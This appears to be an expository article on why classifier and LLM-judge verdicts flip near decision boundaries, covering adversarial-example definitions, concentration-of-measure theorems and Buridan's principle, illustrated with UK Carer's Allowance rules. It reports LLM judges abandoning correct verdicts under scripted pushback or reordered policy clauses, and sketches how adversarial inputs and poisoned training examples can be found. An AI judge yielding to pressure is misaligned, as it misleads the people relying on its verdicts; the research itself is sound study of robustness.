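# Why model judgments flip near decision boundaries, whether this can be avoided, and what it means for trusting them

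## Verdicts, boundaries and the kinds of change that flip them

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into a fixed set of answers, such as spam or not spam, safe or unsafe, grant or refuse. Most classifiers in use today are models fitted to past examples. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of the same work when they grade other models' answers, moderate posts or check documents against a written policy. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge.

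A very small change to a case can reverse a classifier's verdict, and sometimes rerunning the same text is enough. Two bodies of research deal with this. The older one grew out of image recognition. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, trace it to 2013, when two groups showed that altering an image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, could change the label a model gave it. The newer one measures how consistently LLM judges reach the same verdict. Researchers in the two areas don't always mean the same things by "robust", "margin" and "unavoidable".

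### A benefit, a score and a threshold

Suppose a government office uses a model to decide claims for a benefit like Carer's Allowance, which the UK pays to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. According to the government's guidance page, *Carer's Allowance*, a claimant may earn up to £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses. Earning a penny more ends the entitlement, as Centre for Care's *Welfare rights advisers navigating the welfare benefits system* (2026) explains, and the claimant must repay any overpayment.

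The model takes an application, x, and produces a score s(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the applicant qualifies. The office grants the claim if the score reaches a threshold, say 0.5, and refuses it otherwise. We call this verdict h(x). Many decisions made without machine learning also depend on a threshold. Assessors for Personal Independence Payment, a UK disability benefit, give points for difficulty with everyday activities. The *PIP handbook* gives the threshold as 8 points for the standard rate and 12 for the enhanced rate, so someone with 7 points for daily living gets no daily living payment.

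The decision boundary is the set of cases at which the verdict changes. If only earnings vary, the boundary of a correct model is a single point just above £204. If caring hours vary too, the boundary is a line with a corner, because the claimant must pass both tests. A real application also contains free text, with thousands of features that could vary, so nobody can draw the boundary.

A perturbation is a small change to the input, and the margin of a case is the smallest change that alters its verdict. Someone who earns £190 has a margin of £14.01 under the correct rule. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) describes the margin as the shortest step that crosses a decision boundary, and explains that a bank can use it to tell a rejected borrower that a salary €5,000 higher and one loan fewer would have secured the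 money.

The "smallest" change depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an application's earnings go up by £3 and its caring hours go down by 4. If a pound and an hour count as equal units, two entries have changed, the largest single change is 4, and the straight-line distance is 5, by Pythagoras. Part of the problem is that there is no good reason to treat those units as equal. Shafahi and colleagues consider all three measures for images, and a case can be close to the boundary on one of them and far away on another. Distance is even harder to define for text, because adding the word "not" reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep it.

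The margin also differs from the gap between score and threshold, although people often use one as a stand-in for the other. If a pound of earnings never moves the score by more than 0.01, a score of 0.9 guarantees a margin of at least £40. But if the score can jump at a single penny, the margin could be as small as a penny. The score gap does seem to help predict which verdicts will change when a model judges the same case again. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model that returns a probability with each verdict judged the same cases five times, and every verdict that changed was on a case whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

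### Four sources of a flip

A flip is a change of verdict, and it matters a good deal what came before it.

The office might run the application again. An LLM normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so two runs can give different verdicts. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most likely word every time, removes most of this variation. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, explains that some remains on the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. Nothing about the applicant has changed between runs, so if the two verdicts differ and the case has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

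An edit changes the facts on the form, and only some edits should change the verdict. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, describes a carer whose hourly pay rose with the legal minimum wage, which put her 15p a week over the earnings limit. By the time officials noticed, she owed more than £2,000, although her excess earnings came to less than £5. The law requires the verdict to flip over that 15p. Freiesleben's borrower, by contrast, gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she has, although no sensible lending rule would depend on the number of pets.

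A rewording keeps the facts and changes how they are expressed, which is harder than it sounds. "I care for my mother 35 hours a week" and "I care for my mother about 35 hours a week" look like paraphrases, but a strict official might treat them differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine leading models as judges, avoided paraphrases for this reason. It instead appended a string of 64 random characters to the instructions, which changes the input but adds no information.

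Rewording the rule can also flip a verdict, even when the case stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a clear-cut case that a DeepSeek model judged unsafe under the original policy and in all three reruns. When the experimenters moved the policy's exception clause to the front, the model judged the case safe, although the exception had no bearing on it. The paper calls a flip unreasonable if the case is clear and the two versions of the policy are certified as equivalent. It calls a flip explainable if the case is ambiguous or the rewrite is only nearly equivalent.

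Finally, someone can challenge the verdict after it is given. The challenge may contain new information ("you missed the expenses on page three"), in which case changing the verdict may well be correct, or it may only apply pressure. *Jagged Judges* used scripted challenges that included mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority and an invented consensus of other reviewers. In a further test, another LLM wrote new objections over ten turns. Where the right answer was known, *Jagged Judges* labelled a flip corrective if it moved towards that answer and corrupting if it moved away.

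A model's steadiness under one of these changes is poor evidence that it will be steady under another. On deliberately difficult items, the judges in *Jagged Judges* changed 2–9% of verdicts under reruns and other empty changes, and 25–71% under scripted pushback. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine under the empty changes but the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure. In the DeepSeek case, the model gave the same verdict four times in a row, then reversed it when the order of some clauses changed. So a flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes, should be reported with the kind of change that produced it.

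### Three definitions of an adversarial example

An adversarial example, in the broad sense, is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a different or wrong verdict. Researchers have never fully settled whether the verdict must be wrong or only different. Goodfellow, who coined the term, acknowledged in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the community had no standard definition, and by then preferred one that did not require the change to be small.

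Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the competing definitions by asking what one compares the new verdict with. Write x for the original application, x′ for the changed one, and c for the right answer, so that c(x) is the right answer on the original. Then x′ counts as adversarial

- under *prediction change*, if h(x′) ≠ h(x): the verdict differs from the earlier verdict;
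- under *error region*, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the verdict is wrong for the changed application;
- under *corrupted instance*, if h(x′) ≠ c(x): the verdict differs from the right answer on the original.

For photographs, the choice of definition rarely matters. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a few pixels change, so c(x) = c(x′), and a good model usually classifies the original correctly, so h(x) = c(x). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call the first condition the proximity assumption and note that the three definitions nearly coincide when it holds and the model is accurate.

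The proximity assumption fails near an earnings limit, because the limit is meant to make a small change in earnings matter. The table applies each definition to four changes.

| Change to the application | Right answer | Model's verdict | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings go from £203.90 to £204.05; the model applies the £204 limit exactly | grant, then refuse | grant, then refuse | yes | no | yes |
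| Same rise; the model's boundary sits at £210 | grant, then refuse | grant both times | no | yes | no |
| Earnings stay at £120; the claimant corrects a misspelt street name | grant both times | grant, then refuse | yes | yes | yes |
| Same correction; the model was wrong to begin with | grant both times | refuse, then grant | yes | no | no |

The top two rows matter most. Under two of the definitions, a flawless model counts as vulnerable, while a model that does not apply the law between £204 and £210 passes. Only the error-region definition gives the right result for both models. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default, partly because a perfect model then has no adversarial examples.

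The corrupted-instance definition is still right when the input misstates the facts. Suppose the carer still earns £203.90 but a scanner misread the form. The right answer depends on her real earnings, so refusing her would be wrong even if the model applied the limit correctly to the number on the form. The same two forms therefore need a different definition depending on whether her pay changed or only the record of it did.

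The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) is stricter than all three because it requires that the right answer stay the same and that the model be right on the original and wrong on the changed version. Of the four rows, only the street name correction that turns a grant into a refusal meets that test.

The definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues show this with a checklist in which an applicant must meet every condition to qualify, which is roughly how benefits law works. Suppose the true list has four conditions and each answer on the form is a fair coin toss. If a model has learned exactly those four, changing its verdict takes 4/2 + 1/2⁴, or about 2.06, altered answers on average, and no number of alterations produces a mistake. If a model requires the four real conditions plus sixteen needless ones, changing its verdict takes about ten alterations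 on average, so the prediction-change definition rates this worse model as nearly five times as robust. Yet about two alterations are enough on average to reach an application that it wrongly refuses, because after the missing real conditions are met, at least one needless condition is almost certainly still unmet.

This is why more stability is not always better. In the row with the boundary at £210, a small change alters the right answer but the verdict stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against unwanted flips make this opposite failure more common. They took image classifiers with robustness certificates, which prove that no perturbation of a given input up to a stated size changes the verdict, and found changes within that size that altered what human labellers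 saw in the picture.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that requiring slightly too much stability can make the most stable rule disagree with the most accurate one on half of all cases. As a simple example, if half the applicants for the carers' benefit earn £203 and the other half earn £205, a limit of £204 sorts them perfectly. But if no verdict may change when earnings move by up to £5, both groups must get the same answer, and half the verdicts are wrong.

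All of this assumes that c exists. For earnings it mostly does, but Sayce found a conflict even there. The government does not accept capital spending as an expense for the self-employed, yet its own guidance lists a work computer as an allowable expense. If informed people disagree about c(x′), nobody can apply the error-region definition, but anyone can still check whether the verdict changed. Studies of LLM judges therefore tend to start from prediction change. *Jagged Judges* measures every flip against the model's own first verdict, and uses correct answers only for the five of its six datasets that have them.

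### What "unavoidable" could mean

The claim that flips are unavoidable could be about whether a boundary exists, how many cases lie near it, or whether it is in the right place. Evidence on one of these questions does little to settle the others.

A boundary exists however good the model is, so even a perfect model's verdict flips at the limit for Carer's Allowance. That limit was £151 a week in 2024/25, £196 the year after, and is £204 now. Raising it, in Sayce's words, "moves rather than removing the cliff edge".

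How many cases lie near the boundary depends on the applicants as much as on the rule. Chowdhury and Urner measure this with the margin rate, which gives, for each distance r, the share of cases within r of the boundary of the most accurate possible rule. If nobody earns between £195 and £215, the boundary hardly matters. But carers' earnings probably do cluster near the limit. The government has promised to tie it to sixteen hours' pay at the minimum wage, which puts anyone working exactly those hours at that wage right beside it. Claimants also have good reason to stay just below the limit, since they would lose the whole allowance by earning slightly more. For images and text, some theorists have argued that crowding near the boundary follows from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set that is not too small.

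A boundary in the wrong place causes errors, but it need not make verdicts unstable. The model that grants claims up to £210 is wrong about everyone who earns between £204 and £210. A claimant earning £207 could resubmit the form repeatedly, or change the stated earnings by a pound either way, and get the same wrong grant each time.

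## Why any rule that sorts cases must flip somewhere

The claimant on £207 gets a steady answer because her case is about £3 from the model's boundary, though the answer is wrong. A model can't keep its boundary some distance from everyone who might apply unless it gives everyone the same verdict.

### A flip point on every path

Suppose the office's model grants a claim at earnings of £190 and refuses an otherwise identical one at £220. If it grants a claim at the midpoint, £205, the verdict changes somewhere between £205 and £220, and if it refuses, somewhere between £190 and £205. Either way, the gap has halved and its two ends still get different verdicts. Twelve halvings bring the ends within a penny of each other. If earnings could take any value, the halving could go on forever, and the gap would close in on a single figure. Whatever verdict the model gives at that figure, it gives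 the opposite verdict at earnings arbitrarily close to it, so the margin there is zero.

The general version needs only that the space of possible cases be connected, which means roughly that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. If every case had some margin, however small, then every granted case would have a small neighbourhood containing only granted cases, and likewise for refused cases. The set of granted cases and the set of refused cases would then both be what mathematicians call open. By definition, a connected space can't be split into two open sets unless one of them is empty, so the model would have to grant everything or refuse everything.

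Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for classifiers with real-valued features and illustrate it with a standard linear classifier trained on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. The classifier sorted all five correctly, but its output changes at about 0.6946, so 0.7 has a margin of only 0.0054. A tester who checked only the five training points would miss the boundary itself, where the margin is zero.

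They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, which seems too strong. A robustness certificate covers one input, and this classifier's verdict at 1.0 survives any change of up to 0.3. The proof rules out only the claim, made in some definitions of certified robustness, that every input can have a certificate.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if two cases get different verdicts, and both verdicts hold under any change up to a given margin, the cases must be more than twice that margin apart. For example, if claimants on £203 and £205 get different verdicts, a change of £1 or less can flip at least one of them. Otherwise, a claimant on £204 would have to get both verdicts.

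The proof fails if the space has a gap, as it would if earnings between £195 and £215 were impossible, not just rare.

### Two hundred edits

Text doesn't vary continuously, since nothing lies halfway between "mother" and "father". But a similar argument works one edit at a time.

Suppose the model grants one file and refuses another, and 200 single edits lead from the first to the second. If no edit changed the verdict, every file in the chain would get the same verdict as the first, and the model would grant the last one. It refuses that file, so at least one edit flips the verdict. Similarly, Izza and Marques-Silva point out that with discrete features, any classifier that gives more than one verdict fails to be robust somewhere, even if only one feature may change. If the model gives the same verdict each time it sees the same file, the halving method can find an edit that flips the verdict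 in only eight tests.

The theorem guarantees a flip only between cases that the model treats differently, and it does not establish whether the model should treat them differently. One of the 200 edits might change 35 hours of care to 34, in which case the law requires a flip. But all 200 might instead be corrections of spelling and layout. Then every file in the chain has the same right answer, so one of the two end verdicts is wrong, and a better model would not flip anywhere on that chain.

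For the argument to apply to real decisions, the chain must also run through applications that someone might actually submit. Anyone can connect two applications by deleting the first word by word and then typing in the second, but the model is then judging unfinished text for much of the chain, and a flip there does no harm.

### Deciding before a deadline

So far we have assumed that the rule gives a verdict on every case instantly. A physical decision-maker needs time to reach one.

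In a story named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass standing midway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) turns the story into a general claim about decisions. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at x, and Aₜ(x) is its position after t seconds. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that for any fixed t, Aₜ(x) is continuous in x, meaning that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small difference to the ass's position after t seconds. A continuous quantity that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So for any t, even one long enough for the ass to starve, there is a range of starting points from which it has reached neither bale.

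Lamport's general claim, which he calls Buridan's principle, is that nothing can guarantee a yes-or-no decision by a fixed time if the input varies continuously. One of his examples is a driver at a railway crossing with no barrier. When the train comes, a driver who arrived early enough has already crossed, and one who arrived late enough is still waiting. By continuity, some arrival time in between leaves the car on the track as the train arrives. A barrier makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

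Computer designers know the problem from arbiters, circuits that make a yes-or-no decision about a signal that may be changing at that moment. Say a device raises a wire from 0 to 5 volts to request attention, and the processor checks the wire at each instruction. If a check falls in the middle of the rise, the circuit may end up at 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine treat as a 0 and others as a 1. The harm comes from the lack of a definite answer, since it hardly matters whether the processor responds now or one instruction later.

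Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares an undecided circuit to a ball that has stopped on a hump between two hollows. Any imbalance grows exponentially, so the chance that the circuit is still undecided after time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ depends on the circuit. In one of Ginosar's examples, τ is 10 picoseconds, the clock ticks a billion times a second, and the circuit becomes undecided two million times a second. If the designer gives it one tick to settle, which is 100τ, failures come about 4×10²⁹ years apart. At low voltage and high temperature, τ might be ten times longer, and the same design can fail about once a minute even when its input changes much less often. Adding two storage stages gives the circuit three ticks to settle and raises the interval to 1,000 years. Engineers can make failure about as rare as they like by waiting longer, but they can't make it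 impossible.

The reason is the same as in the argument about G and R. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017, written in 1976), Lamport and Palais consider a device that must answer yes or no by a deadline. The device's behaviour depends continuously on its input, and the inputs form one connected piece, since a signal's arrival time can shift gradually. But the outcomes "yes by the deadline" and "no by the deadline" form two separate pieces, and a continuous device can't turn one connected piece into two separate ones. So some input leaves it undecided at the deadline. Allowing the device to answer arbitrarily in hard cases doesn't help, because it must still settle on an answer. Noise doesn't help either, and only makes it impossible to predict which inputs will leave the device undecided.

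The whole argument depends on continuity. Lamport and Palais can derive continuity for devices that obey reasonably well-behaved ordinary differential equations, but they know of no equally general result for partial differential equations. No experiment could confirm an unbounded wait. In practice, Lamport concludes only that a decision may occasionally take much longer than anyone expected.

The principle explains very little about language models. By the time a model judges an application, the text is stored as definite 0s and 1s, and Lamport accepts that ordinary computing steps on such inputs finish on time. Comparing a stored score with 0.5 never hangs. Software can still stall for other reasons. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots that replan at every tick and face two first steps rated almost equally. If committing to a step carries a small penalty, waiting one more tick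 can rate slightly better every time, so the robot stands still. A rule that forces a minimum step should fix this, whereas no rule could fix the problem for Buridan's ass.

People may be more prone than software to failing to decide in time. Lamport suspects that some drivers die because they can't choose in time between two safe options, although nobody knows whether this happens "once in an eon or once a year". If he is right, even the most conscientious person can't guarantee a decision by a given moment. Philosophers have started to ask what this means for blame. Someone who fails to act in time may only have been stuck between two options, which may excuse omissions in a way that doesn't apply to actions. The argument assumes that a human being is a continuous mechanism, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it for people as engineers have for circuits.

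### What the ways out cost

A rule can avoid flipping entirely only by giving every case the same verdict. A driver who always waits for the train will never be hit, but will also sit at an empty crossing for an hour. Other ways to avoid flips still let the rule distinguish some cases, but they have other drawbacks.

The office could abstain from deciding close cases and pass them to an official. Leino and colleagues build image classifiers this way, with a band between classes where the model gives no verdict. The band is wide enough that no small change can move a case directly from one class to another. But abstaining replaces one boundary with two, because a case can now fall right beside the line between "grant" and "pass on" or the line between "pass on" and "refuse". Lamport makes the same objection to a driver who plans to stop whenever he can't decide, because the driver must still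 decide whether he can decide. Abstaining is often still worthwhile, since a delay usually hurts a claimant less than a wrong refusal. However, a wide band leaves many cases undecided. Ordinary models read handwritten digits almost perfectly, but a model that Leino and colleagues trained for a wide safety margin gave a correct and certified answer for only 63% of them.

Instead of giving a verdict, the rule could randomise, giving each applicant a chance of a grant that changes gradually from case to case. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed as a standard of fairness that the more alike two people are, on a publicly agreed measure, the closer their chances must be. Over the chain of 200 edits, the chance has to fall from 1 to 0, so at least one edit must lower it by at least 1/200. A rule that spreads the fall evenly lowers it by exactly 1/200 at each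 edit.

The price is that two people with identical forms can get different outcomes, and so can one person who applies twice. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, count both this and the scope for repeated attempts against randomised classifiers. Someone with a 10% chance who can apply ten times, with a fresh draw each time, has a 65% chance of at least one grant. Wu and colleagues also study a version that draws one threshold at random and applies it to everyone. Identical applicants then get identical verdicts, but after the draw there is a sharp boundary again, in a place chosen by luck, and the total number of grants can vary more between draws. (Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, likewise ends in a verdict with a boundary.)

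Research funders already use lotteries, but usually ones in which a small change in score can still make a proposal's chances jump. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the best proposals win outright, the worst lose, and those in the middle have equal chances. In one example from the paper, an extra point on a review raises a proposal's chance from zero to one in three and cuts the chances of two rivals from a half to a third. In data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, a single point could change a candidate's chance by more than 0.3.

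They propose that the chance of winning should instead rise in a straight line from a score that always loses to one that always wins. A flatter line makes each review matter less, but weaker proposals then beat stronger ones more often. That may be acceptable for grants, where there isn't enough money for every good proposal. But a carer on £203 has a legal right to the allowance, and a lottery around £204 would deny it to some people in her position.

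A coin toss reserved for close cases has the same flaw as the three-tier lottery. Lamport's note on the history of *Buridan's Principle* mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss to avoid disputes over the count. The losing side would then have reason to dispute whether the count was close enough for a toss.

**Graded outcomes.** Lamport suggests that someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream have half of each. The office could do something similar by reducing the allowance by, say, 50p for every pound earned above £204, so that a small rise in pay never costs the claimant more than it brings in. Either the government or the claimants who now get the full amount would have to pay for this, and officials would need exact earnings for more people. The change would also affect only the earnings test, so whether someone provides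 35 hours of care would still be a yes-or-no question unless the payment tapered with hours too.

Grading works only if there is an acceptable outcome at every point between the extremes. Money can be divided this way, but half a visa or half an operation is usually no use to anyone. Even a continuous range of options isn't always enough. Lamport considers an aeroplane that can't stop and must get past a balloon, but may pass it on any side. Suppose planes that start far to the left pass on the left, those that start high pass above, and so on all the way round. If the plane's path varies continuously with its starting position, some starting position must lead into the balloon.

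**More time** lets a driver who faces a tree in the middle of the road stop before choosing a side. This prevents the crash, but the driver could in principle sit there indefinitely. In a circuit, each extra unit of waiting time cuts the chance of indecision by a constant factor, so the arbiter problem is manageable in practice. For the benefits office, waiting helps mainly if it brings in new evidence, such as a missing payslip that moves the case well clear of the limit. If the payslip shows £203.99, the case is still just as close, and the claimant has had no money in the meantime. A rule that refuses any claim still open after eight weeks adds a boundary in time, and some claims will fall on the last day.

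### How many cases lie near the boundary

Connectedness alone doesn't determine how many cases lie near a boundary. Suppose claimants' earnings are spread evenly between £0 and £400. A single limit puts 0.5% of them within £1 of the boundary, while a rule that switched between grant and refusal every £2 would put nearly all of them there. The existence theorem holds for both rules. Izza and Marques-Silva object that an unlikely input is still possible, which matters if someone is deliberately searching for a flip. But an office that wants to know how many of next month's verdicts are fragile needs the margin rate.

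## Why high-dimensional cases can crowd the boundary

When only earnings vary, the number of claimants near £204 depends on what people earn. But if an application has thousands of features, and they vary freely enough, nearly every application lies close to the boundary, almost wherever the office draws it.

Several theorems make this precise. Each describes how much of the space lies within a given distance of some region of cases. In some, the region is the set of cases the model gets wrong, and in others it is every case that gets a different verdict, right or wrong. The choice matters because a model with no errors still gives two verdicts.

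### Coin tosses and caps

Suppose a form has 10,000 yes-or-no boxes and a fair coin decides each one. The number of yeses averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and 99% of forms have at least 4,884. A rule that refuses every form with 5,000 or more yeses refuses about half of them. But 99% of all forms are either refused already or would be if at most 116 boxes, about 1% of the form, were switched from no to yes.

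The count could fall anywhere between 0 and 10,000, but it stays near the middle because each box changes it by only one and the boxes' effects mostly cancel out. This is the simplest case of concentration of measure, and it means that nearly every form is close to a boundary at the middle.

The theorems use isoperimetric inequalities to show that a rule that doesn't count yeses can't keep its refusals further from everyone else than one that does. The classical isoperimetric inequality says that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes in the plane with the same area. If a shape grows outwards by a tiny distance ε, it gains an area of roughly its perimeter times ε, so the circle also gains the least. The grown shape is called the ε-expansion of the original, and it contains the original and every point within a distance ε of it.

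Among regions of the same size on the surface of a sphere, a cap, such as everything north of some latitude, grows least when each region is expanded outward by the same distance. The growth of a cap is therefore a minimum for any other region of that size, however irregular its shape.

On a high-dimensional sphere, a cap that covers only 1% of the surface is close to nearly all the rest. On a globe, such a cap starts at latitude 78.5°, and most of the world is thousands of miles away from it. In 500 dimensions, it starts at about 6°, and in 10,000 dimensions at about 1.3°. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 10,000 coordinates, each is typically around 0.01. As a result, 99% of the surface lies within 1.5° of the equator, and a cap must extend almost to the equator to cover even 1%.

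The concentration function, α, measures how strongly a space behaves like this. For a distance b, α(b) is the largest share of cases that can lie more than b away from a set containing at least half of them. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, α(0.05) is 47.5%, because expanding a hemisphere by 0.05 adds only 2.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 10,001 dimensions, α(0.05) is about 3 in 10 million.

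### A few errors close to everything

Suppose each case has 10,000 features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model gets 1% of cases wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of all regions containing 1% of cases, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least probability when the region is expanded to include every point within a given distance of it.

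So the fewest cases lie near an error when the errors are, say, all the cases whose first feature exceeds 2.33, which make up 1% of the total. Even then, 99% of cases lie within 4.65 of an error, because expanding the set by that distance takes in every case whose first feature exceeds about −2.33. For any other set of errors of the same size, at least as many cases lie within that distance. In general, if the share of errors is Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below a, then at least Φ(a + ε) of all cases lie within ε of an error.

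A change of 4.65 is small compared with the length of a typical case, which is about 100 (its squared features add up to about 10,000), or with the distance between two random cases, which is about 141. Adding features lengthens the cases but doesn't alter the 4.65, so the change becomes smaller in comparison. Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the model's error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the change needed to reach 99% of cases from 4.65 to 7.08.

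The change has to point in the right direction. A random change of length 4.65 would typically move the first feature by only about 0.05 and would seldom flip the judgment. The result therefore applies much more to someone searching for a flip than to a stray typing error.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for any space whose concentration function is known. This function, α(b), is the largest share of cases that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all cases. Suppose the share of errors is greater than α(b₁), and expand the set of errors to include every case within b₁ of an error. If the expanded set covered half the cases or fewer, the cases outside it would make up at least half, so at most α(b₁) of all cases could lie further than b₁ from them. But every error lies further than b₁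 from them, and errors make up more than α(b₁). The expanded set must therefore cover more than half the cases, and expanding it again by b₂ reaches all but at most α(b₂) of them. For normally distributed features, α(2.33) is about 1%, and two expansions of about 2.33 give a total distance of 4.65, as before.

The result covers many spaces, including spheres, cubes and the set of all orderings of a list. It also covers lists of n independent items of any kind, if distance means the number of items changed. If a set makes up a share μ of all lists, at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ of all lists are within b changes of it. For example, if lists have 10,000 items and errors make up 1% of all lists, at least 99% of lists are within 304 changes of an error.

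Independence is an implausible assumption for the features of an application but a more natural one for training examples, and Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same bound to those. Suppose a deterministic learning method makes a wrong decision about one particular claimant for 1% of possible training sets of 10,000 examples. Then for at least 99% of training sets, someone could cause that wrong decision by replacing at most 304 examples with other, correctly labelled ones.

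Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested how close trained models come to the limit on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*. A network had to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search that moved points along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

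Their theorem shows that the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The average distance is greatest when all the errors lie in a single cap, and the proof bounds this case using the fact that a single coordinate on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly normally distributed. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a distance of about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues also compared three network designs at stages of training when the error rate was high enough to measure. All three came close to the theoretical limit, although one had eight layers and 29 million parameters and another had a single hidden layer.

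So on this task, the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, and they could become much more robust only by making fewer errors. A network whose design suited spheres learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range needed for a perfect boundary, and adversarial examples existed. Even a network that started with a perfect boundary acquired adversarial examples within 1,000 steps of training, while its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, kept falling.

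*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extends the error-set result to a broad family of distributions, those that satisfy an inequality due to Talagrand. If we picture the cases in one class as a heap of sand, the inequality holds if we can reshape the heap into any other by moving the sand a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2D). Here D, the relative entropy, measures how far the new heap departs from the old one, and σ is roughly the natural spread of the class.

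Squeezing the whole heap into the errors, whose share is e, gives a heap with D = ln(1/e). Squeezing it instead into the safe cases, those more than ε from any error, gives a heap with D = ln(1/s), where s is their share. Sand moving from one squeezed heap to the other must travel at least ε. It can go by way of the original heap, so the distance between the two is at most σ√(2 ln(1/e)) + σ√(2 ln(1/s)). If ε is large, s must therefore be tiny. With normal features and 1% errors, this argument shows that 99% of cases lie within 6.07 of an error, compared with 4.65 from the exact inequality. Though looser, the argument also covers stretched normal distributions, spheres, and smooth transformations of either.

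Dohmatob also claims that a tiny change to every feature is always enough, about 100 times smaller per feature in our example. This doesn't follow, because the proof reverses an inclusion between two expansions. The half-space is a counterexample. If the errors are the cases whose first feature exceeds 2.33, changing the other 9,999 features does nothing, and the first must still move by up to 4.65. But for a rule that weighs all 10,000 features equally, a shift of 0.047 in each is enough. So whether a tiny change to every feature is enough depends on the rule as well as on the geometry.

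### Classes that border each other

A different argument needs no errors at all. Shafahi and colleagues start from the region to which the classifier gives other labels.

Suppose cases are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and measure distance along the surface. Choose a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The true members of the class may bunch together, but nowhere more than V times as densely as an even spread over the whole sphere. Then a random member of the class is either already wrong or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

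1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

To prove this, let R be the region that the classifier labels c. The rest of the sphere covers at least half of the surface, so by the isoperimetric inequality its ε-expansion is at least as large as that of a half sphere. By a known bound on half spheres, at most a fraction √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface lies outside this expansion. A member of the class is safe only if it is in R and more than ε from every point outside R, so it must lie outside the expansion. Since the density of the class is at most V times the uniform density, the probability that a random member is safe is at most V times that fraction.

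With n = 10,001 and ε = 0.05, the exponential is e^(−12.5), and the outside region covers at most 2.3 millionths of the sphere. The table gives the results for different values of V. Its last column uses the exact size of the region outside an expanded half sphere, about 0.29 millionths of the sphere.

| V | Share wrong or within 0.05, by the formula | Same, by the exact size |
| --- | --- | --- |
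| 1 (evenly spread) | all but 2.3 in a million | all but 0.3 in a million |
| 2 | all but 4.7 in a million | all but 0.6 in a million |
| 100,000 | at least 77% | at least 97% |
| 1,000,000 | no guarantee | at least 71% |
| 10,000,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because, if a class covers the whole sphere evenly and the classifier gives its label to only half the sphere, the classifier already misclassifies at least half of the class. A perfect classifier needs V to be at least 2, as when "grant" and "refuse" each fill one hemisphere. Even without errors, all but a few cases in a million then lie within 0.05 of the other verdict.

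Pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. No single shape gains least in a cube at every size and distance, so Shafahi and colleagues borrow the Gaussian inequality. They turn normal random numbers into uniform ones with a map that shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 of what it was, and carry the result across. If the class is nowhere more than U times as dense as an even spread, the share that is wrong or within a straight-line distance ε of another label is at least

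1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

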